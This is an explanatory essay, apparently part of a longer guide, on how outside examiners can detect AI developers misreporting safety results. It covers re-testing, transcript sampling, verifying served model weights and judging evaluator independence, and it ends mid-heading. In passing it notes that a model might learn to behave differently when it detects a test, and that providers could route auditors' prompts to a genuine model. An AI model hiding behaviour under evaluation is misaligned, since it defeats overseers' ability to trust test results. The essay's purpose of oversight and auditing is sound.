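To fake a test result, a chief executive needs help from people who know the real result, including the engineer who ran the test and whoever keeps the logs. Theranos needed its laboratory staff to cooperate, and two employees went to regulators. Misreading a threshold takes only a few leaders and advisers. One or two executives can sign off and a handful of editors can decide the wording, all without changing the test data.

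Suppose the model broke into thirty of the forty simulated networks. The safety framework's threshold is the ability to break into "well-defended" networks, and the leaders decide that the simulated ones don't qualify. The company then describes the model in its system card as "below the high-risk threshold". The thirty successes remain in the company's files, where every number is correct. The engineer who ran the test may never learn why the leaders discounted it, or may even agree with them.

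Honest leaders could reach the same conclusion, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how differently people can read one rule. Dated records help to tell honest readings from dishonest ones. If the company wrote down before testing that fewer than ten successes would rule out the danger and more than twenty would confirm it, its leaders have little room to reinterpret a result of thirty. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to file such limits with a credible outsider. They would let a company change its interpretation later, because new facts may emerge, as long as it discloses the change.

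An examiner should also compare the date of the sign-off with the date of the results. If the chief executive approved a release on Monday and the results arrived on Wednesday, the results can't have informed the decision, even if the card implies they did. The examiner should then compare the safety advisers' first recommendation with their final one. It's normal for a recommendation to change after new tests, but the examiner should ask for an explanation if it changed after a meeting with the chief executive and there was no new data.

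The wording of a safety claim can mislead even when every figure is accurate. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological test scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The expert scores were already public, so Google wasn't hiding a secret, but saying that a model beats its predecessor leaves a very different impression from saying that it matches an expert.

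Outsiders can seldom see this kind of editing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings. They want auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as the model. An outside evaluator doesn't remove the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, and that useful context may be lost as a result.

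Because so few people are involved, fewer employees can expose the deception, but it is also easier to establish who was responsible. A junior engineer could have lost the results of a bad run, whereas only senior people can overrule the safety advisers or approve the final text. An examiner with little time should therefore start with the system card and work backwards, first comparing it with the internal report the leaders received.

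## Re-running the tests and confirming which model was tested

Most of the records that an examiner would compare with a system card belong to the developer, and a dishonest leader could have staff alter or lose them. A re-test, in which someone who doesn't answer to the developer's leadership repeats the reported evaluation, depends much less on those records. If a system card reports a harmful-answer rate of 2%, an outsider with an account can send the model new prompts and check whether about 2% of the answers are harmful.

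### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In the United States, a new diesel car has to meet exhaust limits in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers through a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's diesels passed because the company installed a "defeat device", software that detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Regulators' checks of some cars already in use hadn't revealed a problem either.

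The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, then paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars on various routes with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation for the high readings. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), says the project award was only about $69,000.

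Some of the gap could have had an innocent cause, since any engine pollutes more on a steep hill than in a gentle laboratory test. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) reports that, after a later study, a researcher at the centre said road results three to four times the laboratory ones wouldn't be surprising. The Volkswagen results were well outside that range.

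The team's report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen did not admit to the defeat device until September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models. The road tests had shown early on that something was wrong, but Volkswagen disclosed the cause only under pressure from regulators who could block its sales.

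In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company also admitted that six unnamed supervisors had agreed to mislead regulators and customers (from 2006 to 2016, according to DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges*). The admission establishes that people with authority over others took part in deliberate deception, but not what the chief executive knew.

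German courts are still hearing cases about who was responsible for the VW diesel scandal, and the news report *VW-Dieselskandal* describes the question as unresolved. The last of five large fraud trials was about to start in late November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026). Re-testing an AI model can likewise show that a number is wrong, but not who knew.

### Repeating a safety test

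The examiner should first write down the claim in a form that test results could contradict, specifying the model version, the kind of prompts, the number of attempts at each prompt, what counts as a harmful answer, and how many harmful answers would raise an alarm. She should give a copy to a third party before running any tests. Otherwise she could choose the alarm level after seeing the results, much as a dishonest leader might reinterpret a threshold.

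Next she needs prompts that the developer hasn't seen. If the developer has trained the model on the original prompts, even by accident, the model will look safer on them than it is. The new prompts should be a random sample of the same kind of material, because harder ones would make an honest developer look dishonest. To check that the two sets are equally hard, she can give both to an unrelated model that has seen neither. If that model does equally well on both but the developer's model does much worse on the new set, the developer's model was probably trained on the original prompts.

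She then runs the new prompts with the developer's reported settings, preferably from an account that doesn't identify her, and grades the answers by the original rules. She keeps every result, so the developer can't publish only its best run.

Suppose the developer claims a harmful-answer rate of 2% and a critic suspects 6%. The examiner draws 300 prompts and decides to raise an alarm if 12 or more answers are harmful. She should expect about 6 if the developer is right and 18 if the critic is. If every prompt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm is

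1 − Σ C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 11,

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 300.

| True rate of harmful answers | Expected number in 300 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 1.9% |
| 3% | 9 | 19% |
| 4% | 12 | 54% |
| 6% | 18 | 95.0% |

The test would therefore wrongly flag an honest developer about one time in fifty, and it would miss a developer whose true rate was three times the claimed one about one time in twenty. It is much worse at catching small misstatements. Telling 3% from 2% this reliably would take more than 3,000 prompts, which is practical if software can grade the answers but not if a virologist has to read each one.

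These figures treat the developer's 2% as exact, but it is also subject to chance. If it came from 6 harmful answers in 300, the examiner should compare the two samples. If both runs were honest and produced 18 harmful answers in total, the re-test would account for 12 or more of them a little over 10% of the time, so a result of 12 would be weak evidence against the developer. A result of 20 against the developer's 6 would be strong evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

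The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If most of them are variations on one trick, they tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated ones.

After an alarm, the examiner should ask the developer for an explanation and then repeat the test with fresh prompts, as California's regulator did with the updated cars. An honest developer with a true rate of 2% would set off both alarms only about once in 2,800 attempts. If both tests set off alarms, the remaining innocent explanations are that the examiner's prompts or grading differed from the developer's, or that the two sides tested different models.

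### Checking stored transcripts

Some tests are too expensive or dangerous to run again. For these, an examiner can check whether anyone has altered the transcripts, the stored records of what staff asked the model and how it responded. If a share s of the transcripts is false, the chance that a random sample of n contains only genuine ones is (1 − s)ⁿ. The sample size needed for a given level of confidence is therefore

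n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − s).

For 95% confidence when 2% of transcripts are altered, the formula gives 148.3, so the examiner needs 149 transcripts. If 1% are altered she needs 299, and if 0.1% are altered she needs about 3,000. The formula assumes a large collection. The test with forty simulated networks might produce only forty transcripts, in which case she should read them all.

Sampling an altered transcript only helps if the examiner can recognise that it was altered. The developer could compute a hash of every transcript on the day of the test and deposit the hashes with an outsider. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later edit to the file changes the code. Without hashes, the examiner might look for answers that don't fit the prompt, or times that don't match the computing records. If 2% of the transcripts are false and these methods reveal only half of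 those, she needs to sample 299 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching one.

The examiner must choose the sample herself from a complete list. She can concentrate on transcripts that staff graded as harmless, since a developer hiding a danger has no reason to invent failures. But sampling can't reveal a run that somebody deleted before making the list, so she has to compare the list with the computing records. Hashes also don't help if staff falsified the transcripts before hashing them.

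### Whether outsiders are using the tested model

If a released model fails a re-test, the developer can reply that it tested a different version. This may be true and innocent if, for example, staff compressed the model after testing to make it cheaper to run. But a dishonest leader could also have staff test a safer version and release a more dangerous one. An outside evaluator also can't confirm that the model it approved is the one customers now use (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

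A trusted examiner who can see both versions can compare hashes of their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Identical hashes mean identical weights. Outsiders usually see only a model's answers, so researchers have developed several less direct checks.

Much of this research is about companies that rent out other developers' models and may secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes an auditor who must avoid both accusing an honest provider and missing a real substitution, even if the provider takes countermeasures. Both errors also matter when the suspect is the developer itself.

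### Comparing the outputs

An auditor can test whether a provider is running the claimed model by statistically comparing the provider's answers with that model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method in which the auditor sends a prompt to the provider and also generates many answers to it on her own copy of the claimed model. She then ranks the provider's answer among her own by a numerical score. If the provider is using the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

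An honest provider may also change the answers by adjusting their randomness, discouraging repetition or adding hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for such differences. For each word or part of a word in an answer, they calculate its surprisal s, which is higher the less likely the claimed model was to produce it. They subtract the surprisal H that the model would produce on average at that point, and combine the differences into a score for the whole answer:

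z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each point. They then adjust one setting, the assumed randomness of the model, until the scores for the whole batch balance around zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers together. Answers from another model tend to remain unusual, so the auditor counts those with a score above 3. She compares the count with what her own copy produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

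One audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in access charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. On 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues then simulated providers that replaced 10% of their answers with those of another model. API-TAIL detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, two earlier methods, including the ranking test, never detected the substitution after the researchers adjusted them for the same honest variation. That comparison may favor API-TAIL, because its creators adapted the other methods themselves.

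API-TAIL was weakest when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. Even when this older release supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor made 400 requests, she detected the swap only 7% of the time. A frontier developer that released a slightly later version than the one it tested would be making a similar swap. It would probably replace all of the answers, which should be easier to detect, but the experiments didn't test full replacement.

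One service openly added its own instructions, and the method also flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. A flag therefore shows that something differs from the expected setup, but the difference may be harmless and the provider may have announced it.

A larger obstacle is that the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, which the developer of a closed frontier model keeps to itself. An evaluator without the weights can measure the model's outputs statistically during testing and again after release, then compare the results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes such a comparison for a user who sees only the model's answers. The comparison can show that the model has changed since the first measurement, but not whether the change made it more dangerous.

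Some services also report how likely the model was to choose each of several words, which makes changes to the model easier to spot. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to monitor 189 services every hour for more than four months. The researchers estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. They found 37 suspected changes, across 29 services and seven providers. Nobody knows how many were real, because the researchers had no independent record of the changes. One provider said it couldn't share details but made changes regularly. If unannounced changes are this common, finding one is a reason to ask for an explanation rather than evidence of fraud.

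The paper on the ranking test warns that a provider who recognises an auditor's unusual prompts can send only those prompts to the genuine model. The auditor should therefore use ordinary-looking prompts sent from ordinary accounts. This is harder with safety tests, because a request for help with a cyberattack is itself unusual.

### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a protected part of the computer records a hash of the software it loads and signs the record with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. That software can be set to run a model only if its weights match a published hash. An outsider checks the signature and compares the published hash with the one from the safety test. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts AI models, says its Modelwrap system uses this method to guarantee that it serves one specific, unaltered set of weights. This is the vendor's own claim, but the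 principle is well established.

This kind of evidence is available now, but according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the guarantee for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a bigger weakness when the suspect is the developer, because its leaders may control the building and the machines. They would still need skilled employees to carry out such an attack, and any of them could later report it.

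### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets an outsider check which model produced a reply without trusting the developer's hardware or seeing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each reply, it produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights generated the text. Forging a proof that passes the check should be practically impossible.

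Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best such proofs were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) reached 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only on small models.

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good. The published measurements use Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for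 a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check.

Proving a reply uses about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, and 94 times under the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Few companies would do this for every customer, but a re-test needs far fewer proofs. At the published speed, 300 replies of 1,024 tokens would take about 47 minutes to prove on one chip and 85 minutes to check.

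An examiner could also use the transcript formula for spot checks. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve can prove replies after the model has produced them. The examiner could therefore collect replies from ordinary accounts, choose 149 at random and only then ask the developer for proofs. If 2% of the replies had come from another model, she would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that the developer couldn't prove. Proving all 149 would take about 23 minutes. The developer couldn't send just the checked requests to the approved model, because it wouldn't know which ones she would choose.

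The evaluator has to record the commitment during the original safety test, because a commitment made on release day proves only that customers have been using the same model since then. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request also rules out most tests of long tasks, such as the hacking puzzles on which models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Anthropic says its paper, its formal proofs and the running code may not match exactly. It has published the code, so other specialists can look for discrepancies.

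Faster methods offer weaker guarantees. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks only a sample of the computation, which cuts the time required from minutes to milliseconds. *TOPLOC* takes compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity. In the paper's tests, it detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision without any errors, but laboratory tests don't show how it would perform against a developer determined to evade it. For an occasional audit, where a few extra minutes hardly matter, the stronger proof seems the better choice.

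### Tests that are hard to repeat

Mei and colleagues cite experiments in which different serving software could change a model's output even with the same weights and settings. This adds to the ordinary variation between honest runs, so an examiner should first run part of her test several times on one model to measure this variation. If the rate of harmful answers varies between 1% and 4% across those runs, a difference of two percentage points from the system card means little.

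A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to do this, but an AI model could learn it in training without anyone intending it. A re-test that closely copies the original could then produce the same misleadingly low number. Matching results would be evidence that the developer reported its result honestly, but weaker evidence that the model is safe. The West Virginia engineers avoided this problem by testing the cars in normal driving. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is studying its behavior in real use, with protections for customers' privacy.

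Some tests are too dangerous for most outsiders to run. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an examiner needs relevant experts, secure premises and a way to keep the answers secret. A government institute may have all of these, but a journalist won't. If nobody suitable can repeat the test, reading a sample of the transcripts under supervision is a reasonable substitute, though it can't show whether the original questions were any good.

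A developer may also run a powerful model internally for months before release, and its directors or a government may rely on its safety claims during that time. Anyone who wants to repeat the safety tests before release needs the developer's permission, so the people whose claims are in doubt can set the terms of the evaluator's check.

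## Judging whether an outside evaluator is independent enough

A developer that lets an outside evaluator test a model before release also gets to negotiate the terms. Some terms leave the evaluator free to report whatever it finds, while others give the developer little more than a respected name to print in its system card. Six questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who chose the evaluator?
2. Who pays it, in money or in kind?
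3. What may it see, and who decides when it asks for more?
4. Whom may it interview, and who picks them?
5. Who controls what it publishes?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

A dishonest leader may need to control only what an evaluator sees or what it can publish, not both. An evaluator that has seen every file is little use to the public if the company can block its report, and the right to publish everything doesn't help an evaluator that never learns a second test run took place.

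Who chooses and pays an evaluator matters because an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to please whoever hands it out. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more truthfully after a reform that, among other things, stopped the plants from choosing and paying them. Rewards can also come later or in forms other than fees. Lincoln Savings hired the partner who had audited it, and an AI evaluator may depend on a developer for computing power or for being invited back.

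What an evaluator learns from interviews depends heavily on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose twenty people in a research division of a hundred know that someone deleted a bad run of the test with forty simulated networks. An evaluator who picks fifteen of the hundred at random has about a 97% chance of speaking to at least one of them. If the company supplies the fifteen names, it can leave out all twenty. Even with random selection, an interviewee who knows about the deletion may say nothing, especially if a manager will find out who talked.

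An evaluator's independence depends partly on what rights the company has over the published report. Letting the company correct factual errors does little harm. Letting it redact secrets can be reasonable, provided the evaluator may disclose that material was removed and say whether it affected the conclusions. A right to edit or veto the report gives the company's leaders control over the result. The unproven accusation against Evolv was that it had helped edit an outsider's report.

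### What an audit can rule out

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions.

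Level 1 was the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information than Level 1, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. Auditors can rule out "materially significant deception by the auditee" only at Level 4. Brundage and colleagues judged that Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

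If a company announces in 2026 that outsiders have audited its safety claims, the audit almost certainly couldn't rule out lying by the company's leaders. It could still find honest mistakes, weak arguments and careless lies, but a leader who controls the records can prepare them for the auditor, much as Theranos prepared its demonstrations. The technology has improved since January, and a cryptographic proof can now show which model produced a reply, but not whether staff disclosed every run.

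Brundage and colleagues also recommend safeguards for the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The auditors would choose their own measures, and the board would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment, but they call for urgent work on alternative payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

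The co-authors include employees of three evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. But the safeguards would also bind these evaluators, so this is only a mild reason for suspicion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. Its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is an unusually good example because METR published its disagreement with the company and described what it wasn't allowed to show.

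Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case about several dangers, including that AI models will speed up the development of their successors, perhaps faster than anyone can make them safe. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied this danger at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, read a private version of the risk report, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

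In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

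The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, apparently near that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by then. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk is high. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect that the threshold had already been crossed.

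METR's companion estimate shows how hard the matter would be to settle. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. On one set of benchmarks the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures measure how fast the models improve, which isn't quite the same as how much AI speeds up the research. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

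The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, and thought the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A director deciding about a November model can't rely much on a finding that the July models were low-risk.

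An examiner should also look at the threshold itself. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its framework since the previous risk report. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but a revision can also make a result that would have crossed the old threshold fall just short of the new one. An examiner can check whether this happened by applying the old and new wording to the same evidence.

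### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published reports, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster.

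That reason is plausible. Data on how a leading developer trains its models, and how well each method works, would be valuable to rivals. If the worry is that AI development is moving too fast, helping other developers catch up could make things worse. But the same reason would justify redacting almost anything interesting in a report about the speed of AI research, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular redaction was necessary.

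METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is a reason to want a second team to see it, because an outsider who disagrees with METR's reading can't check that reading against the evidence.

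It would be better for someone other than the company to judge the redactions. In a partial precedent, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, and commented on the company's redaction decisions. This gives readers at least one outsider's opinion on whether the company removed passages to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

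The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence by itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter METR review that came out in October. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions. However, METR had seen only the company's internal risk report, so Anthropic had less to worry about. METR had more access in the later assessment, but the report readers received was missing much of the evidence.

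METR's rights have varied between its reports on the same company. In its September summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text, which METR then approved for the system card. Most of that assessment relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. Readers who see METR's name in a system card should therefore check the terms of that particular assessment.

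### Why the difference in wording isn't evidence of fraud

The public sentence matched the private report's central estimate, so it is hard to call false, but it left out the company's doubt. If the threshold is near a factor of two, that doubt might have changed a careful reader's decision, so the omission was arguably material.

The other evidence needed to show fraud is missing. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which recorded the doubt, and the contrasting sentence was published even though the company could have redacted non-public information. A leader trying to conceal the doubt would be unlikely to give an evaluator that version. The redactions don't change this much, because they kept the evidence from readers but not from METR, which saw it and still judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

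The access worked as a check because it let METR compare what Anthropic had written for itself with what it told the public. This comparison is one of the most important when only a few people decide the final wording. Without the private version, METR could have argued that the public estimate was poorly supported, but it couldn't have known that Anthropic shared some of that doubt.

However, METR's access had a large gap. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it couldn't re-test the scores that Anthropic supplied. There is no sign that anyone falsified the scores, but METR would have struggled to detect falsification with these methods. The work went beyond Level 1 in how much METR could see, but remained far from Level 4.

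### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and too narrow, because the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

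OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table shows what each will examine, based on the assessors' announcements and the OpenAI passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

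| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; six staff for four months | Two reports; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts; six weeks | A report on released models only |
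| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward? | Saved versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training? | The model's internal workings, through Goodfire's software | Mainly findings for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

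Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to answer most of the six questions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The pilot lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could end the relationship by not agreeing to it.

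Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This leaves the public uninformed about the period when a developer relies on a powerful model that outsiders can't test. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. This reporting line to the board could be the most valuable term in the agreement if the chief executive were hiding something from the directors.

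Apollo's rules on interviews are more worrying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

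OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. A company has fair reasons to want such confirmation, since one engineer may misunderstand a test and a published rumour is hard to retract. But the rule is a weak defence against dishonest leaders, because an employee who wanted to report a deleted run would have to accept that the company might learn about the conversation before the evaluator heard the story.

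The terms, which Apollo Research describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), do include some protection. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If a report listed several such refusals about one test, an investigator would know where to look next.

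Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. That gives Apollo useful knowledge, but it now has to assess alignment work close to its own earlier research. Mowshowitz thinks the role of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, and Goodfire's work may be useful engineering, but a reader shouldn't treat that work as an audit of what OpenAI tells the public.

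### METR's ties, size and lack of authority

METR is open to three objections wherever it works: its staff belong to the same small research community as many of the people they assess, its teams are tiny, and it has no authority to make a developer answer questions.

Excluding every evaluator with ties to developers would exclude much of the expertise, because people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked with the people who build them. It is better to ask what ties the people on a particular review have, such as former employment, shares, close relationships or a pending job offer. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

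METR says it takes no money from developers for this work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations, although AI companies supply access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors can have interests too, so it is worth checking whether any large donor owns part of the developer under review. METR probably depends more on access than on money, since donations can't replace an invitation into the company.

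METR has nevertheless criticised a company that keeps inviting it back. Its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the first version of the report got wrong.

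None of this proves that METR would publish something seriously damaging to Anthropic. Their disagreements so far have concerned evidence and wording, and in both reviews METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. The November finding also posed little commercial danger. As Chan and Huamani note, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. A harder test will come when METR thinks a risk is high and Anthropic wants to release the model anyway.

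Small teams can achieve a good deal when the company cooperates. METR reports that one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, did the same at OpenAI. A flaw in a monitoring system stays in place while evaluators look for it, but leaders who want to hide a test result can delete it, transfer the person who knows about it, or wait for the evaluators to leave. Two or three people with a fixed end date are at a serious disadvantage when searching for evidence that leaders are hiding.

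Anthropic has responded by widening access. In October it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and use of its internal tools, while keeping the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Having more than one evaluator would help, because a company that ended one arrangement would still face questions from the others. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, added that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

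Developers can fairly argue for some limits, because a visitor with an employee's access could leak valuable secrets, even by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Such risks justify secure computers and careful vetting, but they don't explain why an employee should need permission to talk to an evaluator who is already inside the building.

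### What a bank examiner can do

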